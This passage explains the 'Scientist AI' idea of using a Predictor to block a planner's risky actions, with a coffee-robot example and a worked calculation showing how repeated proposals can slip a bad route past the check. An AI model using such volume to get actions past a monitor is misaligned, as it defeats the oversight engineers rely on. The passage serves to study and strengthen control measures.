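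Scientist AI suggests using the goal to block actions without pursuing it. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely consequences before the patch is installed. For the coffee robot, a planner could propose a route and the Predictor could estimate how likely the user is to object. If the estimate is 4% and the engineers have set a limit of 1%, the arm doesn't move. The report then only needs to be good enough to recognise a bad route, and no machine tries to achieve the reported goal as fully as possible.

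A planner that keeps proposing routes can still get a bad one past the check, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the check wrongly accepts one bad route in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. If the planner proposes a thousand bad routes, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Engineers can reduce the risk by limiting the number of proposals and, as *AI Safety* recommends, by adding independent verification and controls that don't depend on the Predictor.
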